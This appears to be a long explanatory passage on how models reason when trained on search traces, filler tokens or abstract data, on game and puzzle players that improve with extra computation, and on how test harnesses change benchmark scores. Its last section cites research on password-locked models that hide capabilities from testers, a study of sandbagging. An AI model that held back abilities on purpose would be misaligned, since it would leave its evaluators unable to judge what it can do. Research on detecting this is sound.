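Checking its own work helps a model only when there is an error to find. Du and colleagues followed one long, ultimately correct answer to a geometry problem in which the model twice suspected it had made a mistake. The first time, it suspected an error in the problem set-up, and the probability of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. The sentences expressing the two doubts read almost the same. When the researchers asked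 other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, the stronger ones did better than a simple baseline but still missed many.

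## Transformers trained on records of search instead of human text

Every reasoning-trained model described so far started from human text. But a search program can also record how it reached an answer, as a person does in a worked solution. The program tries moves, drops those that lead nowhere and returns to earlier positions. If it logs each action as a few tokens, researchers can train a transformer on the logs, called search traces, and they can produce as many traces as they want.

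### A search trace for a small maze

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, made their traces with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of cells that it has found but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps still needed, then explores the cell with the lowest total. In a maze, the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

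The table shows the whole search for a path through a three-by-three maze, from column 0, row 2 to column 1, row 0.

| Action | Cell (column, row) | Steps from the start | Estimated steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0, 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Explore | 0, 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Find | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Explore | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Find | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Find | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Explore | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Find | 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |
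| Explore | 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each row becomes five tokens. The third row, for example, is "create 0 1 c1 c2". Rows for exploring a cell begin with "close". The plan comes after the trace and lists the four cells on the path. The trace also includes cell 1, 1, which the search found but never explored.

### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. They trained some models on the problem, the search trace and the plan, and others on the problem and the plan alone, with no human text in either case.

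On mazes, the traces helped most when training data were scarce. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, models trained with traces stayed fairly accurate, while models trained only on plans became much less accurate. Even a trace model with 15 million parameters clearly outperformed a plan-only model with 175 million. The trace models had to write far more, but for over 90% of the test mazes they wrote thousands of tokens without an error.

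The Sokoban results show a smaller advantage. The percentages come from 200 new puzzles, so one puzzle is worth half a point.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Solved | Solved with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| Trace and plan | 45 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Trace and plan, after self-improvement | 45 | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| Plan only | 175 | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| Trace and plan | 175 | 95.2 | 93.2 |
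| Plan only | 757 | 96.5 | 92.2 |

The largest plan-only model solved the most puzzles overall. For puzzles of this size, the trace made the task easier to learn and let a smaller model do it, but models could also learn it without the trace.

The self-improved model in the table is Searchformer. The researchers first trained a model on traces from a version of A* that broke ties at random, so that the model learned to write different valid traces for the same puzzle. They then sampled 32 attempts at each training puzzle. If the shortest attempt ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original trace, it replaced that trace in the training data. After three rounds, Searchformer needed 26.8% fewer search steps than A* on the test puzzles it solved optimally. As in reward training, an automatic check selected among the model's own attempts, but here the model began by imitating a program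 instead of people.

### Stream of Search

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked with Countdown, the number puzzle later used to compare Qwen and Llama. One of their problems is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution takes three operations: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. Their example search trace for the same problem contains 31 operations. It starts with 74 − 44 = 30 and soon reaches 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12. It then goes through four other branches before returning to those two numbers and finishing with 30 − 12 = 18.

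The researchers wrote 12 simple search strategies and ran them on 500,000 problems. Only about 57% of the search traces reached the target, but the researchers kept the failed ones in the training data. They trained one transformer with 250 million parameters on these traces and another on direct solutions to all 500,000 problems. The model trained on search traces solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on direct solutions.

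Both of Gandhi's models wrote out intermediate steps, unlike Lehnert's plan-only models, which had none to learn from. The difference between Gandhi's two models comes from seeing mistakes and how to recover from them, which finished solutions leave out. Human text may often leave these out too, since backtracking was rare even on mathematical web pages. The comparison does favour the search model in some respects. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but search traces are much longer, and the search model could try many combinations in one answer.

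The search model was still slightly less accurate than the 12 strategies were on average. Those strategies are programs that always calculate correctly, whereas the model had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per trace.

Three rounds of fine-tuning the model on its own correct traces added about 5 points to its accuracy, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short traces added about 6. The improved models solved around 36% of 10,000 training problems that the original trace had failed to solve, and about 4% of another 10,000 that none of the 12 search strategies could solve.

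### How to get such a model to reason

The prompt "Let's think step by step" is useless with Lehnert's models, because their vocabulary doesn't contain those words. Gandhi's model was trained on traces that use some English labels, such as "Exploring Operation", but only in a fixed format, so an English request would be unfamiliar input for it too.

These models reason by default when given a problem in their training format, because a search trace followed the problem in every training example. The closest equivalent to a trigger phrase is the start of the trace itself, such as the token "create". A program that writes logs usually starts them the same way, whereas people introduce explanations in many ways, which may be why so many phrases worked on GPT-3.

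### Traces that belong to a different maze

A search trace has an exact meaning, so software can check every line of it. Researchers can therefore test whether a model needs correct steps, which is difficult with ordinary prose. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from random weights on A* traces for mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The vocabulary had 944 tokens. Their checker simulated each action and rejected a trace at the first illegal one.

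Models trained on correct traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid trace. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths followed a valid trace. In a separate experiment, on problems that needed longer searches than any in training, the share was about 52% for the hardest group. The model solved only 16% of that group, so its answers were failing as well as its traces.

The researchers then shuffled the traces among the training problems, so each maze kept its correct path but had a trace from an unrelated maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. The caves in the last column come from a generator that none of the models trained on.

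| Training mazes | Traces in training | Same kind of maze | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | From other mazes | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| With loops | From other mazes | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did at least as well on these tests as the models trained on correct ones, and far better than the model trained without traces. Reward training with GRPO raised the accuracy of the correct-trace model for mazes with loops from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

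In a smaller experiment with 50,000 examples, shuffling a few of the traces made the model less accurate. Accuracy rose again as the proportion of shuffled traces grew, and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This would make sense if a model learns how much to rely on its trace. It can learn to use traces that are all correct or ignore traces that are all shuffled, but neither approach works consistently with a mixture.

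A model can benefit from writing a trace even if it doesn't use the trace's content. In the shuffled data, the trace gives no information about the maze, so training doesn't teach the model to write intermediate results for that maze. But each written token still gives the network another position at which to process the maze internally. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

Other work suggests that the content matters on some tasks, even if the wording doesn't. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) trained models on multiplication and on dynamic programming, which builds an answer from stored partial results. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chains had little effect. Replacing whole numbers with special tokens that stood for them helped with five-digit multiplication but hurt when the tokens had to store larger numbers. *State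 over Tokens* (2025) recommends treating a chain of thought as the stored state of a computation rather than as an English explanation.

### Dots in place of steps

If a trace can help without containing information about the problem, a row of dots might help too. Dots did not help LaMDA in 2022, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a small transformer can learn to use them.

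In the main task, 3SUM, the model has to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and the model adds the digits in each position separately and drops the tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items work, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both leave zero. A written solution lists the sum of every pair, here 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The model then has to find a pair whose sum is canceled by a third item. Here, 73 and 27 add up to 90, which 10 cancels.

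The researchers trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters from random weights on 10 million examples. Half the examples contained written sums, and the other half had dots in their place. With lists of 12 three-digit items, the model was right 100% of the time after writing only dots. A model trained to answer immediately reached 66%, close to guessing on this data, even though it made five times as many passes through its training data. Both methods worked with six items.

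Another experiment tested whether the model was calculating at the dots. The researchers froze a model trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots, then retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Fourteen items form 91 pairs, so about half the dots should be enough to hold one sum per pair. Accuracy reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

This method works because the pairs don't depend on each other. One layer can add a different pair of items at each dot simultaneously, and the next layer looks for a matching third item at every dot. Dots can't generally replace written steps when each step needs the previous result. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a polynomial number of dots, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit it has when answering without a chain of thought.

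Even on a suitable problem, models needed the right training examples to learn to use the dots. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than when answering immediately. Their only guidance was the final answer, which doesn't show what to calculate at each dot. The researchers also tried training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human explanations, but in eight of nine runs the model didn't learn to use the dots. Models learned a procedure they could transfer from written tokens to dots only when the training chains were lists of independent sums.

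Results from larger models have since weakened the claim that models always need special training to benefit from filler text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler text raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short systems of equations from 31% to 61% without training in its use. Another very large model, from the Qwen family, barely benefited on their tasks.

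### Abstract data before ordinary text

The models in these experiments can solve mazes, number puzzles or sums, but they can't read a word problem. Several research groups have tried to combine the two approaches by training a language model briefly on abstract data before its ordinary pretraining.

*Procedural Pretraining* trained transformers on the output of simple algorithms that sort a list, remove duplicates, merge two lists or produce balanced brackets. Training small transformers on brackets raised their accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10% to 98%. The benefits disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens within the training sequences, so they depended on the structure of the data.

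They then trained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on the abstract data followed by ordinary text, code or mathematics. The smallest effective amounts of abstract data added only 0.1 to 0.3% to the total number of tokens. With the abstract data, models could reach the same prediction error using 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The paper presents the method as a warm-up that complements standard pretraining.

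In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious aim of pretraining a model entirely on synthetic data and using a limited amount of human text only to teach it meaning. Their current method, which they call an early prototype, uses a grid of 144 cells, each with one of ten values. A small neural network with random weights updates every cell according to its neighbours, and each sequence uses a different network. To predict the next grid, the transformer must infer the update rule from the earlier grids.

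After training on 164 million tokens of such grids, models with up to 3 billion parameters generally had 4 to 6% lower perplexity on ordinary text. The effect on reasoning was small. On GSM8K, the percentage of problems a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. That model had also trained on mathematical web pages and GSM8K's training problems, so the grids had not replaced human explanations.

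Even this preparatory benefit may depend on how the models are initialized. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) used the original settings and reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from the grids. When they changed the random starting values of the vectors that represent tokens, both models improved, but the one without abstract data improved more, and the gap closed.

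In tests with brackets, grids, a name-lookup task, and code, using part of a fixed amount of computation on abstract data never beat using all of it on ordinary text, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text and they had to be repeated. When the abstract data was added on top of the normal amount of training, brackets and grids helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion. The models also lost their abstract skills during later training on language. Mixing in abstract data throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve their language performance.

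Stern and colleagues did not test the sorting and merging tasks from *Procedural Pretraining*, so the gains from those tasks may hold up better. At most, this work shows that abstract data can prepare a language model to learn from human text, not that it can replace that text.

### Where the procedures came from

People still designed the procedures behind the training data, even when it contained no human text. Researchers published A* in 1968, and Lehnert and colleagues chose what its traces would record. Gandhi and colleagues designed the 12 Countdown strategies and chose to record moves and backtracking but not the programs' estimates of each position. In Pfau's experiment, researchers worked out how to split 3SUM into independent sums before any model learned to do so.

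Chance plays the largest role in the grids used by Lee and colleagues, because random networks supply the rules. People still chose the grid size and, to exclude the simplest patterns, kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink to less than half their size. Searchformer learned to search in fewer steps than the program it was trained on, and the Countdown model solved problems that none of the 12 strategies had solved, but both models started from procedures that people had designed.

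## Game and puzzle players that do better with more time to compute

The transformers trained on search traces wrote out their steps as tokens. Programs that play games or solve puzzles usually write nothing between moves, but some of them also do better when they compute for longer. AlphaGo Zero, the Tiny Recursive Model (which solves puzzles on coloured grids) and a small network that plays Sokoban all improve with more computation to some extent, and none of them learned a language.

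### AlphaGo Zero and its built-in search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, first learned from thousands of games between people. AlphaGo Zero skipped that stage and learned by playing against itself, starting from completely random moves (DeepMind, 2017).

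In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program with two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes in the current position and the positions just before it. In one pass, it produces a probability for each move and a value from −1 to 1, where 1 means the player to move is sure to win.

A program could stop there and play the most probable move. AlphaGo Zero first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree. At every position s, it takes the move a with the highest score,

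Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, and P is the probability that the network gave the move. N is the number of simulations that have taken the move, the sum covers all moves b from the same position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as N grows, so the average value gradually counts for more than the network's probability.

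Suppose c is 1 and the network gave move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, and B has 20 visits and an average value of 0.15. A scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 10/81 ≈ 0.20, and B scores 0.15 + 0.2 × 10/21 ≈ 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though the network gave A the higher probability.

When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path with the result. At the end of the search, the program plays the move with the most visits.

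The search also produces the training data. In self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For every position it stored the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network's value v and probabilities p to minimize

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the value toward the actual result, and the second moves the network's probabilities toward the search's choices. The network thus learned to give in one pass an answer that had taken 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search started from a better network. Silver and colleagues describe the search as a policy improvement operator, because it turns one rule for choosing moves (a policy) into a stronger one.

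### The network with and without search

The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days on 29 million games against itself. DeepMind then held a tournament that also included the network on its own, playing its most probable move. The other programs in the table had five seconds per move. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning.

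| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) rates top human professionals at around 3,600 to 3,800. The comparison is rough because those ratings come from a separate list, but AlphaGo Lee's rating is consistent with it. Tested without search, the network would have rated below the best professionals, but with search it was far above them. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap between the two versions means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

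AlphaGo Zero's designers built search into the system and trained the network to guide it, so nobody had to discover later that search helps. Users can adjust the time or the number of simulations per move, much as they can set a token budget for a reasoning-trained model.

The raw network was trained for 40 days, partly by copying the results of searches, and it learned to do in one pass much of what earlier programs needed a search for. On its own, it came within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

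AlphaGo Zero did not need human games. DeepMind trained a network with the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of self-training. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and used some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It did not learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, until late in training.

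People supplied the rules of Go, which let the search work out the position after any sequence of moves and score finished games exactly. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the rules. A system that reasons about medicine or law has no exact simulator like this to search with.

The method did work for other games with exact rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version with separately trained networks for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. In 100 chess games at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also improved faster with extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo,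 a leading shogi program, which suggests that a network trained to guide its own search makes good use of added computation.

### A Sokoban player without a search program

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a network would learn to use extra computation without a built-in search procedure. It used Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Lehnert and colleagues later used for their search traces. Guez and colleagues' levels have four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

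The training was model-free, meaning the agent had no simulator to try out moves in and learned only from the rewards for its actions. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The reward did not encourage the agent to think before acting, and the penalty per step discouraged delay.

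The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, keeps a memory from one move to the next. This memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. In the main version, three layers update the memory three times per move, using the same weights each time. If s is the memory, i the encoded picture of the board and f one run through the three layers, the update at step t is

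s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

This gives nine layers of serial computation for each move. Because the memory carries over between steps, an agent that stands still can continue its computation from the previous step. Waiting six steps adds 54 layers of serial computation before the first move. A row of dots can't add serial computation to a transformer in this way.

After training, Guez and colleagues made the agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level while it saw the same picture. The DRC networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, which an earlier agent had failed to solve in ten attempts, when they had this extra time. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

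In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own version, with 1.29 million parameters. It solved 76.6% of medium levels without waiting. They report that waiting six steps improved this by 4.7%, which would bring it to 80 or 81%, and that performance declined slightly beyond 16 steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of the same kind of network, reports the same gain for ten steps, so the exact number of steps may not matter much.

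The extra time mainly prevented hasty moves. On levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait, which can block the way for the other boxes. Waiting helped more on levels with longer solutions.

People found a similar effect in GPT-3 the following year. Both trained systems did better with intermediate computation that their objectives had not specified. But the prompt "Let's think step by step" also indicates what kind of text should follow, while waiting gives the Sokoban agent no new information, so any improvement must come from what the network does with the extra updates.

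On the hardest set of levels, a DRC network with nine separate layers solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A built-in tree search guided by a much smaller DRC network solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

### Evidence that the agent forms plans

Better results after waiting don't prove that the network plans, because extra updates could improve its choices in some other way. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. They define planning as forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does.

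They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

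The way the arrows changed from one update to the next suggested that paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. The network also sometimes abandoned a short route that was blocked in favour of a longer one. During training, the plans emerged at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation.

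A network may contain information it doesn't use, so both groups also changed the internal numbers and observed what the agent did. Bush and colleagues tested this on simple handmade levels, and Taufeeque and colleagues on difficult standard ones. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment, a probe for box directions correctly predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. When the researchers altered the network so that this probe gave a different direction, the agent's action changed to match in 49% of cases. Some of the failures involved directions that would have trapped the box. The rate was 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three other directions worked.

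In the same test on the agent's own future movements, the probe was fairly accurate, but changing what it read altered the agent's action only 7% of the time. Accurate prediction therefore isn't enough to show that the network uses the information a probe reads. The network seems to store its plan mainly as movements of boxes and to derive the agent's steps from those.

The two groups differ over whether this amounts to search. Taufeeque and colleagues use that word only for a process that produces several plans, estimates the value of each and chooses the best. They could not find where the network might store a plan's value, and the waiting time a level needed did not match the number of positions A* explored to solve it. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan by rules of thumb. This is compatible with much of what Bush and colleagues observed, because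 a network could extend a path from both ends and repair it without comparing complete plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards by replacing its output layers with simple probes. The adapted network solved long zigzag corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares, but failed on boards of 16 by 16 or larger, however much extra time it had to compute.

### Walking in circles to gain time

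Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, which left the puzzle unchanged and lost the agent 0.1 points per step. The version they studied had no action for standing still, so the agent could delay a push only by walking in circles.

Several results suggest that most of this pacing gives the network time to improve its plan:

- Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most harm.
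- The plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and improved 60% faster per step during it than at comparable times outside one.
- Making the agent wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps on 60% or more of the levels.

They also retrained the network with an action for standing still that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The agent replaced many of its circles with standing still, but the total number of steps it spent on the two stayed about the same.

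The agent had therefore learned to give itself some extra time by default, much as R1-Zero learned to write longer answers. Testers still gained by making it wait even longer, probably because the agent's reward shrank with delay, while the testers' count of solved levels did not. In this experiment, each step of delay reduced every later reward by 3%, so six steps of waiting multiplied all later rewards by 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole reward comes at the end and that waiting raises the chance of solving a level from 77% to 81%. The expected reward then falls by about an eighth, from 0.77 to 0.81 × 0.83 ≈ 0.67. A pause therefore increases the expected reward only on levels where the first plan is poor enough, though it can raise the chance of a solution on any level.

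### When reward alone makes thinking worthwhile

Reward can also make pausing more common only if a pause improves the agent's next move. If the agent would make the same mistake after waiting, it just loses points by waiting, and training discourages the pause. The Sokoban network updates its memory three times on every move, so even ordinary play trains those updates to improve its choices. Most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps.

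Hanna and Corrado (2025) study this condition in general terms in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Be Enough for Thinking?* They add "thought actions" to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which change the agent's internal state but earn no reward and do not affect the outside world. They prove that whether an agent learns to use thought actions depends on its starting policy, the rule by which it chooses actions before training. That policy must already contain better behaviour that a thought action can bring out, so that taking the action amounts to a step of policy improvement. AlphaGo Zero's search provides that step by design, while an agent without a search needs internal states from which it already acts better.

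This fits the Countdown experiment, in which reward training helped Qwen much more than Llama. Qwen already checked its work and tried alternatives before that training. Pretraining on human text is one way to produce a starting policy that benefits from thinking. The Sokoban network shows that reward can produce such a policy without text when the network's design makes repeated updates useful.

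### A tiny network that revises its answer

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has only 7 million parameters and solves puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as moving every shape to the nearest edge, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People designed these puzzles, so TRM learned from human-made problems and answers, though not from language. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero produced its own training games, and software generated the Sokoban levels.

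TRM repeatedly applies the same small network to an internal state. In outline, if x is the puzzle and z the state, each step is

z_{t+1} = f(x, z_t),

and the model can turn any of these states into a complete answer grid. During training, the researchers compared the model's answers with the correct grid at several steps, which encouraged each repetition to improve on the last. It is natural to credit the model's success to this repetition.

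In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues tested that explanation in December 2025 on a public version of the model and 400 puzzles. The official procedure makes 1,000 variants of each puzzle by swapping colours, rotating or reflecting the grids and shifting their contents, then runs TRM on each variant and takes the most common answer. The model has also learned a separate list of numbers for each puzzle's identifier. The table shows the results of changing one part at a time.

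| Procedure | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Official procedure | 40.00 |
| One attempt, no voting | 29.25 |
| Voting, same blank identifier for every puzzle | 0.00 |
| Voting, wrong identifier | 0.00 |
| Voting, answer taken after the first step | 38.25 |
| Voting, answer taken after the fourth step | 40.50 |

Voting accounts for 10.75 points, or 43 puzzles, while the steps after the first add only 2.25 points, or nine puzzles. Running the model for six steps, two more than in training, made no difference. The 40.00% and 40.50% figures differ because they come from separate runs of the procedure.

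The experiment may understate the value of repetition, because it used voting at every depth. A thousand votes can correct some of the errors that later steps would have corrected in a single attempt, and the study doesn't report how one attempt improves from step to step. Repetition during training may also have improved the first step. Still, the result suggests that this version of TRM, unlike the Sokoban agent, gains little from running longer on one variant of a puzzle.

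The identifiers are a bigger problem for claims about general reasoning. When given the wrong identifier, the model solved nothing, even though it still received the puzzle itself. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier may retrieve a stored procedure for one puzzle, which the shared network then carries out, but they have not checked this inside the model. They note that the test puzzles had different identifiers from those in the training set, so the model wasn't just recalling training answers. But they question how easily it could handle a new puzzle that has no identifier.

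The model's small size makes the voting practical. One attempt took 32 milliseconds on the researchers' hardware, so 1,000 attempts in a row would take about half a minute. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters took over four seconds per attempt and solved about 2% of the puzzles after simple fine-tuning. The researchers did not let it write a chain of thought, so its score is weak evidence of what language models can do on ARC.

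### Text-trained models that reason in vectors

Language models can also repeat internal computation instead of writing more words. Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, feeds a model's internal vector back in as its next input without turning it into a token, and Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model to repeat a block of its layers a variable number of times. *RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added such a loop to pretrained Qwen3 models by repeating three middle layers and training only the added parts. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was 50.0% accurate with one pass through the loop, 54.7% with two, 53.6% with eight and 47.5% with sixteen. When a trained component set the number of passes for each question, accuracy rose to 56.9% with an average of about two. The model wrote only short final answers, so the gain did not come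 from written steps. These models had learned from human text before the loop was added, so the results show that a text-trained model can do some of its reasoning in vectors. The Go and Sokoban players show that extra computation can also help a system that never learned from text.

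## Testing a model whose training is unknown

A tester who knows how a system was trained has some idea of how to elicit its abilities. For example, the word "First," worked on GPT-3, while a transformer trained on A* traces needs the token "create". A tester without that knowledge has to experiment, and a low score may only mean that the tester used the wrong method.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives working definitions of exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well across typical inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary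 is not. The capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know any prompt that works.

### One model and two harnesses

A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and controls how many attempts it gets. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on a benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

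The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so Astra's 62.7% is not simply the share of games it finished.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The table gives Astra's scores in per cent at each effort setting.

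| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. More effort mostly improved results with the Standard harness, although "none" did better than "low", which ARC Prize doesn't explain. Effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

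OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to reason with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products work the same way. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest a similar effect.

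Both harnesses used the same model. The Provider Adapter gave Astra no hints about the games but let it keep its own earlier work. This is reasonable elicitation by Greenblatt's definition, so the 62.7% understated what Astra could do. A tester who didn't know that OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available would have had no particular reason to suspect the harness.

The gap doesn't show which of the two features mattered more, because ARC Prize changed both together. It also doesn't show that memory was the only obstacle for earlier models, since GPT-5.6 Sol had both features and still reached only 38.3% on the public games. The lower score is still valid, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and argues that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way.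 It does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

Comparisons between models are misleading when their harnesses differ. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

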